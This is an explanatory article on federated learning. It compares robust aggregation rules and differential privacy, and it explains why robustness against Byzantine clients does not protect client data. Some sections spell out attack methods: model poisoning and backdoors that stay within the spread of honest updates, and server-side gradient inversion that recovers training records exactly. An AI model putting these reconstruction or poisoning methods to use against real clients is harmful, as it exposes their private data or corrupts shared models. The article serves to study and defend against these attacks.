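# Why robust aggregation protects model accuracy but not client data privacy in federated learning

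## Federated learning and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. For example, a keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people type, which includes passwords and private messages. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" recogniser among the early uses. A training run on phones may draw 50 to 5,000 devices into each round from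 a population of millions, while a federation of hospitals or companies typically has between 2 and 100 members.

In federated learning, some clients may send bad results, because of a fault or on purpose, and make the shared model worse. Separately, someone may work out a client's private data from the results it sends or from the final model. Robust aggregation rules combine clients' results so that a few bad ones cannot pull the model far, but they do little to protect private data. A single round of training is enough to show why.

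### One round of training

A model is a list of $d$ numbers, called weights. Even a small image classifier that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 of them. A loss function measures how wrong the model's prediction is on a given record. The gradient of the loss is another list of $d$ numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises. Moving every weight slightly against its gradient therefore lowers the loss, and training mostly repeats this step many times.

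In the template that Avent and colleagues give, a round runs as follows.

1. The server picks the clients for the round. Phones may qualify only while idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server broadcasts the current weights, $w_t$, to those clients.
3. Each client computes an update from its own data.
4. The server combines the updates. This is the aggregation step, and it is where a robust rule would go.
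5. The server applies the combined update to the model and gets $w_{t+1}$, which the next broadcast carries to the clients.

McMahan and colleagues described a simple and a more economical way of doing the third step. In the simple one, client $i$ computes a single gradient. Suppose there are $n$ clients, client $i$ holds $m_i$ of the $m$ records in the federation, and $F_i(w)$ is the model's average loss on those $m_i$ records. Client $i$ sends $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$, and the server computes

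$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, g_i ,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The weighted sum equals the gradient of the loss over all $m$ records together. So if every client takes part, the server makes exactly the step it would have made with all the data in its own hands.

The trouble is that training needs thousands of such steps, and phones have slow uplinks. In the economical version, Federated Averaging, each client starts from $w_t$ and takes many gradient steps on its own data before it sends anything. These are the local steps. A client with 600 records that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 20 × 600 / 50 = 240 local steps and then communicates once. If client $i$ ends at weights $w^{i}_{t+1}$, the server averages:

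$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, w^{i}_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, \Delta_i , \qquad \Delta_i = w^{i}_{t+1} - w_t .$$

McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with single gradients. Here, "update" means either the gradient $g_i$ or the change in model weights $\Delta_i$. Work on robust aggregation mostly replaces the averaging weights $m_i/m$ with $1/n$, which prevents a dishonest client from gaining influence by inflating its record count.

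### Four adversaries

Avent and colleagues classify attackers by where they gain access: a client device, the server, the models that engineers see during development, or the released model. The point of access determines what an attacker can see and change.

A Byzantine client may send anything in place of an honest update. The name comes from distributed computing, where it covers faulty machines as well as hostile ones. One such client can control a plain average. If the other $n-1$ clients' updates add up to $s$, the Byzantine client can send $nv - s$ to make the average exactly $v$, for any $v$ the attacker chooses. An attacker who does not know $s$ can still ruin the model by sending an extremely large update.

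Studies differ considerably in how much the attacker knows. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, let up to $f$ clients collude and adapt to what they saw in earlier rounds, but do not let them impersonate honest clients or watch their messages. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, point out that many attack studies give the attacker the honest clients' data or gradients, which presumes a privacy breach before the attack begins. The stealthy attackers in *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes a new robust rule, are weaker because they neither coordinate nor observe anyone else's updates. A robust rule's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these attackers it was tested against.

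A Byzantine client's attack on the model is called poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training records, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. Model poisoning is most common in federated learning, because clients send their own model updates to the server. For example, flipping the labels on a client's training images is data poisoning, while reversing the sign of an honest update before sending it is model poisoning. A robust rule uses only the updates, so it cannot directly tell the two apart. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower the model's performance in general, from targeted attacks, which degrade one task and leave the rest intact. Targeted attacks are harder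 to notice from overall accuracy.

The second adversary is whoever controls the server, who in the basic protocol can read every update from every client in every round. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn about clients' data from the updates it receives. McMahan and colleagues noted in their original paper that if a text model's input is a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They also argued, correctly, that an update never contains more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, but this does not guarantee that any particular update reveals little. Avent and colleagues state that the basic protocol carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

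A malicious server departs from the protocol. It can, for instance, change the structure or weights of the model it broadcasts so that the clients' updates reveal more about their data. It can also damage the model, which is a problem for robust aggregation because the server normally runs the robust rule. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) therefore includes a corrupt aggregator in its threat model and adds a public record that clients or outside auditors can use to check that the server computed the prescribed rule.

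A curious client sends honest updates and studies the models it gets back. With plain averaging, the difference between $w_{t+1}$ and $w_t$ is the average update, and the client knows its own share of it. Subtracting that share leaves the other client's update exactly in a federation of two, or the sum of the other four updates in a federation of five. In *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), the server is fully trustworthy and the attackers are curious clients who train a generative network, one that learns to produce realistic samples, to imitate other clients' data. A client can also be both Byzantine and curious, and Yue and colleagues study this "maliciously curious client".

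Finally, an outsider may obtain the finished model. Avent and colleagues note that a phone maker may install it on hundreds of millions of devices. Someone who partly compromises a device can query the model and read its answers (black-box access), and someone who fully compromises it can read the weights (white-box access). Either may attempt membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. NIST observes that encrypting everything during training does not prevent this, because the attack uses the finished model.

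| Adversary | What it sees | What it can change | Do robust rules target it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine client | The shared model in the rounds it joins | Its own update | Yes, up to $f$ such clients |
| Server | Every update in every round | Nothing if honest-but-curious; the broadcast model and the aggregation if malicious | No |
| Curious client | The shared model in the rounds it joins | Nothing beyond its honest update | No |
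| Outsider | The finished model, or only its answers | Nothing | No |

The last column reflects how the designers describe their rules. Yue and colleagues say that the main purpose of three standard robust rules, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, is to protect the model, not the clients' data. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* assumes an honest server in its threat model. Researchers who address both problems tend to combine two methods. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a framework for banks and hospitals, treats the curious server and the Byzantine clients as simultaneous, independent threats and assigns a separate defence to each.

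### Two questions about the same system

The first question is whether the final model is close to what the honest clients alone would have produced. Write $H$ for the set of honest clients. The target is then a model with low loss on their data,

$$F_H(w) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} F_i(w) .$$

Minimising the loss over all $n$ clients is impossible, because nobody can find out what data, if any, a Byzantine client holds. Xiang and colleagues measure success by the distance between the trained weights and the weights that minimise $F_H$, or by the length of the gradient of $F_H$ at the trained weights, which is zero at a minimum.

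The second question is what each party can infer about one client's data, and it needs a separate answer for each party. Avent and colleagues, for example, describe a system that protects data more strongly against the analysts who receive its results than against the server's administrator.

How well a system protects model accuracy is no evidence of how well it protects client privacy, or vice versa. Suppose a robust rule always returned the exact average of the honest updates. It would protect accuracy as well as any rule could, but a server running it in the ordinary way would still receive every update in readable form, and clients and outsiders would still get a model that reveals whatever the honest average reveals. Conversely, a server that discarded every update and published random weights would leak nothing about any client, but its model would be useless.

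### Differential privacy

For the second question the standard yardstick is differential privacy (DP). A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one protected unit, such as one record. The algorithm would publish any given output with nearly the same probability if that unit were different. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise.

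Suppose an attacker attempts membership inference, and let $S$ be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "yes, the record was there". Suppose also that the attacker answers yes 1% of the time when the training data contained a different record instead. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the attacker can answer yes at most about 2.7% of the time when the record really was there. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about 1.1%. With $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, and the formula no longer limits this attacker. The term $\delta$ must also be tiny, because an algorithm that picked one of $n$ clients at random and published that client's data in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

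Differential privacy limits only what a person's own data adds to what others can infer about them, so it does not stop every inference. In draft guidelines on differential privacy, NIST (2023) gives the example of a survey showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. A reader may then guess that a particular Joe enjoys them, even if he never took part.

A differential privacy (DP) guarantee holds only against parties who see nothing beyond the output of $A$. If each client adds noise before sending its update (local DP), the output is the noisy update, and the guarantee holds against the server as well. If a trusted server adds the noise after aggregation (central DP), the guarantee holds against other clients and outsiders, but the server still receives every update without noise.

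A differential privacy guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. Under record-level protection, neighbouring datasets differ in one record; *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), for instance, defines them as differing by the replacement of a single training example. Under client-level protection, which many papers call user-level, they differ in everything one client holds. Record-level protection can be much weaker for a client's whole dataset. Suppose a client has 100 records, each protected with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. Replacing the records one at a time multiplies the permitted ratio by $e^{0.1}$ each time, so the guarantee for the whole dataset weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$. NIST's draft gives the example of a log of taxi journeys, where record-level protection hides any single trip but not the address a passenger goes home to every night. Xiang and colleagues make the same point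 about a specialised hospital, whose patient records are so similar that protecting each one separately leaves the hospital's overall pattern recoverable.

Client-level protection closes that gap, but it is harder to provide in a small federation. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) hides whether an institution took part in training, and its simulated federation has five institutions, so hiding one means hiding a fifth of the participants.

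Xiang and colleagues adapt the client-level definition to federations with Byzantine clients. Neighbouring datasets differ in the data of exactly one honest client, the output is everything the server publishes over the whole run, and the inequality must hold whatever strategy the Byzantine clients follow. The definition assumes a trustworthy server, so it does not limit what the server itself can read. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, is one way to limit this.

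## What robust aggregation guarantees about the model

A robust rule replaces the plain average, in which a client's influence grows as its update gets further from the others. Suppose five clients each propose a change to a single weight. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075, and a Byzantine client sends −20. The average of all five is −3.14, so the server would move the weight in the wrong direction, about three times as far as the honest clients proposed.

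The standard robust aggregation rules, against which new ones are still compared, date from 2017 and 2018 and draw on older statistical work on averages that tolerate a few extreme measurements. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Chen, Su and Xu gave a form of gradient descent that tolerates faults in just under half of the machines. Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum the same year, and Yin and colleagues studied the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

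### How each rule computes its result

To compute the trimmed mean, the server sorts the $n$ values it received for each of the $d$ weights, deletes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the remaining $n-2f$. In the example with $f=1$, it deletes −20 and 1.3, and the average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is 1.0. The server has to delete from both ends because it does not know which way an attacker will push the average, so it also deletes the honest value 1.3.

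The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value for each weight, or the average of the two middle values when $n$ is even. In the example, the middle value is 1.0. This rule does not require knowing $f$. Like the trimmed mean, it can take one weight from one client and the next weight from another, so its output may not match any client's update.

Krum compares whole updates and works in three steps.

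1. For every pair of clients, the server computes the squared distance between their updates, over all $d$ weights together.
2. For each client, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other clients. The total is the client's score.
3. It outputs the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

With five clients and $f=1$, each score covers two neighbours. The client that sent 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The clients at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05, the one at 1.3 scores 0.13, and the one at −20 scores 877.81. Krum therefore returns 1.0. Its formal guarantee requires $n \ge 2f+3$, or at least five clients for one attacker. The variant Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, commonly with $m=n-f$. Here it averages the four honest updates and returns their exact mean, 1.075.

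The geometric median is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance $\sum_i \lVert z-x_i\rVert$ to all the updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The ordinary average minimises the total *squared* distance, so one remote point can dominate it. With unsquared distances, every client pulls on $z$ equally hard, however far away it is. At 1.0, the clients at −20 and 0.9 pull down and those at 1.1 and 1.3 pull up, so the pulls cancel and 1.0 is the geometric median. When the model has many weights, there is no direct formula for $z$, so the server approximates it by starting from a guess, averaging the updates with weights inversely proportional to their distance from the guess, and repeating from the new point.

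### The formal guarantee

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined a single measure that fits all of these rules. Let $f<n/2$. A rule $R$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every group $U$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_U\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_U\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_U$ is the average of the updates in $U$.

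This guarantee holds for all updates, so it covers the worst case. The Byzantine updates can be any vectors, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or strategy.

The inequality has to hold for every group of $n-f$ clients because the server does not know which clients are honest. In the example, the client that sent −20 might be an honest hospital with unusual patients, and the client that sent 1.3 might be the attacker. The honest average would then be −4.25, and an output of 1.0 would miss it by 5.25.

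The left-hand side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The inequality therefore bounds the error relative to the spread. If the four values near 1 are the honest ones, the spread is 0.022 and the squared error of the output 1.0 is 0.006, about a quarter of it. If −20 is honest and 1.3 is not, the squared error is 27.6, but the spread is 82.7, so the ratio is a third. The output must equal the honest clients' common value when they agree exactly, but it may lie far from their average when they differ widely. The ordinary average fails for every $\kappa$, because an attacker can increase the left-hand side without limit while the right-hand side stays fixed.

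The inequality has no term for who reads the rule's $n$ inputs, so it guarantees nothing about privacy. In practice the server reads them all, because robust rules work by inspecting and comparing individual contributions, as Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) note in *GISKARD*.

The inequality also puts no limit on how much the output depends on any one client. Krum satisfies it while returning an exact copy of one client's update, so anyone who learns the output 1.0 in the example has learned what one client sent. An aggregation rule's sensitivity is how far its output moves when one honest client's data changes, and a small $\kappa$ does not by itself make the sensitivity small.

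### Limits that no rule can remove

The first limit is on the number of attackers $f$ among the $n$ clients, which the definition requires to satisfy $f<n/2$. Suppose two of four clients send 0, the other two send 1, and $f=2$. If the clients that sent 0 are honest, the output must be 0, because the honest clients agree. If the clients that sent 1 are honest, it must be 1. The inputs are the same in both cases, so no rule can give the required output in each.

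Some error is unavoidable even when fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. Suppose there are five clients with $f=1$, and four send 0 and one sends 1. If the client that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest clients agree and the rule has to output 0. But the rule receives the same values if that client is honest and one of the others is Byzantine, so it outputs 0 again. The honest average is then 1/4, the spread is 3/16 and the squared error is 1/16, a third of the spread. The same construction with general $n$ and $f$ shows that $\kappa$ can never be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state this lower bound for the smallest $\kappa$ that a rule achieves, which they propose as the proper measure of its robustness.

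The table compares the floor with what the known proofs guarantee in a federation of 20 clients. The first three rows use formulas from Allouah and colleagues. The Krum and Multi-Krum rows use newer formulas from Bareilles and colleagues, who also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | $n=20$, $f=1$ | $n=20$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$ | 0.35 | 2.7 |
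| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Krum | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $\frac{\left(\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}+f/\sqrt{n-f}\right)^2}{n-2f}$ | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Floor for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The proven values are upper bounds, so a rule's actual $\kappa$ may be lower than the one in its row. Krum's, however, cannot be much lower when attackers are few. Bareilles and colleagues show that with 20 clients and one attacker it is at least 0.9, about sixteen times the floor. This is because Krum selects a single client's update, which is usually some way from the average even when every client is honest.

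What this means for training depends on heterogeneity. The usual measure is a number $G$ such that, at every setting of the weights, the honest clients' gradients lie on average within a squared distance $G^2$ of their mean. Allouah and colleagues consider gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule in place of the average. After $T$ rounds the returned weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\lVert\nabla F_H(\hat w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,\bigl(F_H(w_0)-F^*\bigr)}{T},$$

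where $F_H$ is the average loss over the honest clients, $F^*$ is its lowest value, and $L$ limits how quickly the clients' gradients change as the weights move. The second term disappears with more training. The first stays, and a better algorithm can shrink it only so far, since every method leaves an error of order $(f/n)\,G^2$ on some problems. Xiang and colleagues prove the limit again as $f/(n-f)$ times $G^2$, which is the same up to a factor of two when $f<n/2$. The cause is the ambiguity in the example of four zeros and a one. An honest client with rare data and an attacker who imitates such a client send the same update, and a rule that ignores the one also ignores the other. If honest clients all held similar data, $G$ would be near zero and so would the unavoidable error.

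Rules with a poor $\kappa$ can get closer to this limit if the server mixes the updates first. In the nearest-neighbour mixing of Allouah and colleagues, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. If the rule alone guarantees $\kappa$, the combination guarantees at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. With 20 clients and one attacker, mixing lowers Krum's bound from 6.2 to about 3. With four attackers, it raises the bound from 7.8 to 17.5, so the guarantee improves only when attackers are rare.

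The measured gain from mixing was larger. Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and data that differed sharply between clients. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. Under the worst of five attacks, Krum reached 10.2%, the median 19.5%, the trimmed mean 27.5% and the geometric median 57.9%. With mixing, the four reached between 70.1% and 79.0%. These figures are each run's best accuracy during training, which overstates all the results equally.

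### The cost when nobody attacks

A server does not know how many attackers there are, so it must guess. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analyze the effect of a wrong guess in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. If the server prepares for $\hat f$ attackers and the true number is $f\le\hat f$, the lowest achievable error grows in proportion to $G^2\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. If the server guesses too low, training can diverge.

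The trimmed mean was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients. One set of runs had no attackers, and in another, four clients sent random noise.

| Server prepares for | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
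| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

In a federation with no attackers, protecting against four lowers accuracy by about 2 points when clients hold similar data and by 17 when their data differ strongly. Assuming two attackers when there are four leaves the model no better than chance. The columns with attackers show an easy case, because those attackers send random noise, which is among the crudest attacks.

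Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the same drop in performance on medical data collected by real institutions, rather than on one dataset split artificially. The study used 54,214 training runs on heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer survival data from six regions and skin-lesion images from six centres. The table gives the results when there is no attacker but the server still guards against one and weights all clients equally. Centred clipping, which the earlier tables do not include, shortens any update that lies beyond a set radius from a reference point.

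| Rule | Heart disease (accuracy) | Breast cancer (concordance index) | Skin lesions (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | not applicable | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | not applicable | 69.0 | 23.2 |

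The concordance index is the percentage of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order of survival. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each lesion type, so common types do not outweigh rare ones. Krum and Multi-Krum have no guarantee with four hospitals. On the breast-cancer data, Krum selected the update from Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients, more than four times as often as it would have if it had selected every region equally often. It never selected the update from the South.

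The loss is also uneven across institutions. The median-type rules and centred clipping gave less influence to whichever institution's updates lay furthest from the others. On the heart data, that was the Swiss hospital, which had 30 patients in the training set. On the skin images, it was the largest centre, which had over half the data, and the median cut its influence to about half an equal share. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust rules, also notes that these rules can discard honest updates as outliers, and offers mixing as a remedy.

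Malkani used linear models and first passed the skin images through a fixed pretrained network. This made so many runs practical, but the results don't show how large these drawbacks are when clients train every layer of a deep network.

### Accuracy under attack

In Malkani's attack runs, each institution took a turn as the single Byzantine client. With the plain average, the skin-lesion model lost 9.4 points and the breast-cancer model lost 8.8, averaged over the attacks and attackers. Robust rules limited the losses to between 2.2 and 5.5 points for the skin-lesion model and between 1.5 and 2.9 points for the breast-cancer model. They did not help on the heart data, where the equally weighted robust rules ended between 64.1% and 65.0% and the plain average ended at 64.3%.

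A small federation also loses accuracy because the attacker's honest data is missing, and a robust rule that excludes the bad update cannot replace that data. Malkani measured this loss separately by rerunning each experiment without the attacking hospital. When the largest skin centre attacked, the robust rules with equal weights lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its data was missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 more because of what it sent.

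Weighting clients by their number of records can remove the protection entirely. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the images. A weighted median always returns the value from a client with more than half the weight, so the output was that centre's update in every round, whatever the other five sent. When the centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. With equal weights, the median withstood the same attack.

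The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of rule. In one set of tests in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), Krum's accuracy stayed above 90% under four of six attacks, but fell to 71.3% under a fifth and 10.4% under the sixth. The geometric median stayed above 90% under five and fell to 9.2% under the sixth. The lowest accuracy was 33.6% for the trimmed mean and 52.8% for the median, each under a different attack. Averaging over the attacks would hide these failures, even though an attacker can choose an attack that works.

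Robust rules also weaken as the share of attackers grows. In *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), every baseline scored over 98% on handwritten digits with 20 to 30% of clients attacking. With 40% attacking, the geometric median scored about 88%, below the plain average's 92.9%. With 45 to 50% attacking, it scored 70.9% and the plain average 81.2%. Robust rules can lose even more accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) found that several robust rules scored close to 1%, the level of guessing, while its own method scored 37.5% with 40% of clients flipping labels. All three papers propose a new rule and use the older ones as baselines, so their settings probably show the older rules at their weakest. Malkani proposes no new rule and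 finds smaller failures, though with fewer attackers and simpler models.

### Attackers who stay inside the honest spread

The $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee allows an error proportional to the spread of the honest updates, and a careful attacker can use that allowance in every round. Suppose the Byzantine client in the five-client example sends 0.95 instead of −20. Its nearest neighbours are 0.9 and 1.0, so its score of 0.005 is the lowest and Krum returns 0.95. The plain average would have been 1.05, which is closer to the honest average of 1.075.

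An established attack, "A Little Is Enough", applies this idea to every weight. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and sends the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. Malkani tried it with a multiple of one on the heart data. The worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points under the plain average, which is within the margin of error, and 9.5 points under the median. The median depends on the order of the values, and one extra value below the middle shifts that order for every weight at once.

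*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an adaptive attack that plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misclassify any input containing it. After each round, the attacker tests the new shared model on its own triggered examples to estimate whether the server's rule accepted the last malicious update. If it did, the attacker makes the next update more aggressive, and if not, it makes the next update look more ordinary. The attacker needs only the shared model, which every client receives, and doesn't need to see the honest clients' updates or know the server's rule. Against nine robust rules on two datasets, this adaptive method raised attack success by 47.07% on average.

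Backdoors are generally hard for robust rules to stop, because the guarantee limits a distance and a backdoor may need only a small, well-aimed change. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. Four simulated airlines, each with 50 engines, trained a model to predict from sensor readings how many flights an engine has left and whether failure is near. One airline altered 30% of its training examples, setting a temperature sensor to an unusually low value at the last reading and labelling the engine healthy. It then trained normally, so its update had an ordinary size. The attack's success was measured by how often the finished model classified a failing engine as healthy when the altered reading was present.

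| Rule | Attack success | Prediction error on clean data, with the attack | Prediction error, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.9% | 16.9 flights | 16.6 flights |
| Trimmed mean or median | 49.8% | 17.4 flights | 16.7 flights |
| Krum | 6.4% | 19.6 flights | 18.7 flights |

With the plain average, the error on clean data barely changed, so checking only ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the attack. Krum stopped most of the attack, but it added about two flights of error even when all clients were honest.

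The federation had only four clients, which affects each row. With four clients, the trimmed mean and the median are the same calculation, so they share a result. Krum needs at least five clients for its guarantee against one attacker, so its 6.4% is an empirical result that the guarantee doesn't cover. That figure is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With six clients, where the guarantee does apply, attack success fell from 45.8% under the plain average to 3.4% under Krum. On a harder dataset with four clients and six flight conditions, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

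Krum was less dependable against cruder attacks. When the attacker reversed and enlarged its update, the error was near 19 flights in four of the five runs. In the other it was near 41, because Krum had selected an honest airline whose model fitted the others' engines badly. Mitra and colleagues also doubt that Krum would withstand a better backdoor, citing another 2026 study in which an attacker poisoned only the few layers that a backdoor needs and got past both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean with up to 97% success.

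## What a server can reconstruct from individual updates

Robust rules compare the clients' updates, so a server that runs such a rule in its ordinary form holds all $n$ updates in readable form before it rejects any. An honest-but-curious server can keep copies and study them later.

The server still sees the updates it discards. In Malkani's breast-cancer runs, for example, Krum never selected the update from the South, yet the server received it in every round. If the rule keeps rejecting updates from an honest client with unusual data, that client is as exposed as any other and gains less from taking part.

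Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from a client's update. How much a server can recover depends on the model's structure, how long the client trains before sending the update, and whether the server follows the protocol.

### Reading a record off the gradient

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every entry of its input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias $b$:

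$$z = w\cdot x + b .$$

Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which passes $z$ on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The weights $w$ and the bias $b$ affect the loss $\ell$ only through $z$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell/\partial w}{\partial \ell/\partial b}$$

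whenever the bias gradient is not zero. A client that sends its gradient sends both the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose a client trains on one record with two features, (2, 5), and the bias gradient at some neuron in a fully connected layer is 0.3. The weight gradient is then 0.3 × (2, 5) = (0.6, 1.5). The server receives both gradients, divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, and gets (2, 5) exactly. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero has zero gradients and reveals nothing, but one active neuron is enough. *ARES* (2026) notes that the division returns only the direct input to the layer, which is the record itself if the layer comes first in the network and otherwise whatever the earlier layers computed from the record.

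Clients usually average their gradients over a batch of records, which mixes the inputs. For example, suppose a batch contains the records (2, 5) and (4, 1), with bias gradients of 0.3 and 0.1 at the same neuron. The averaged weight gradient is (0.5, 0.8) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2.5, 4), which is three quarters of the first record plus one quarter of the second, in proportion to their bias gradients. If the second bias gradient were −0.1, the result would be (1, 7), which does not lie between the two records.

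Mixing protects less than it seems to, because a layer has many neurons and ReLU activates each one for only some of the records. If another neuron responds to the first record alone, the ratio of its weight gradient to its bias gradient is exactly (2, 5). *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses records recovered this way to recover others. The server knows the model's weights, so once it has a record and its label, it can compute what that record contributed to every other neuron's gradients and subtract it. At the mixed neuron, the first record contributed (0.3, 0.75) to the weight gradient and 0.15 to the bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves (0.2, 0.05) and 0.05, whose ratio is the second record, (4, 1). Each recovery can leave other neurons with a single unknown record, so the process often continues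 until the server has recovered the whole batch. Decoders for a family of error-correcting codes work the same way.

In experiments, a server that only observed the gradients of an honestly trained network recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, and every record in a tabular batch of 64. The recovered records were exact, and the server could verify each one without seeing the originals. *SPEAR++* (2025), the previous best method for an honest-but-curious server, handled batches of about 65 with the same number of neurons and failed at 150. The newer attack still requires the client to send the gradient of a single batch and the network's first layer to be fully connected with ReLU. Networks for tabular data often have such a first layer, but image models mostly begin with convolutions.

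### Searching for data that fits the update

Without such a layer, the server can search for the data instead. It starts from a guess, such as an image of random noise, and computes the gradient that the guess would have produced on the same model. It then adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent, and repeats this thousands of times. If $g$ is the client's gradient, the server looks for

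$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x}\; \mathrm{dist}\bigl(\nabla_w \ell(x),\, g\bigr) + \lambda R(x),$$

where $R$ penalises implausible data, for example images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The server often infers the labels separately beforehand, because they leave clear traces in the last layer's gradient.

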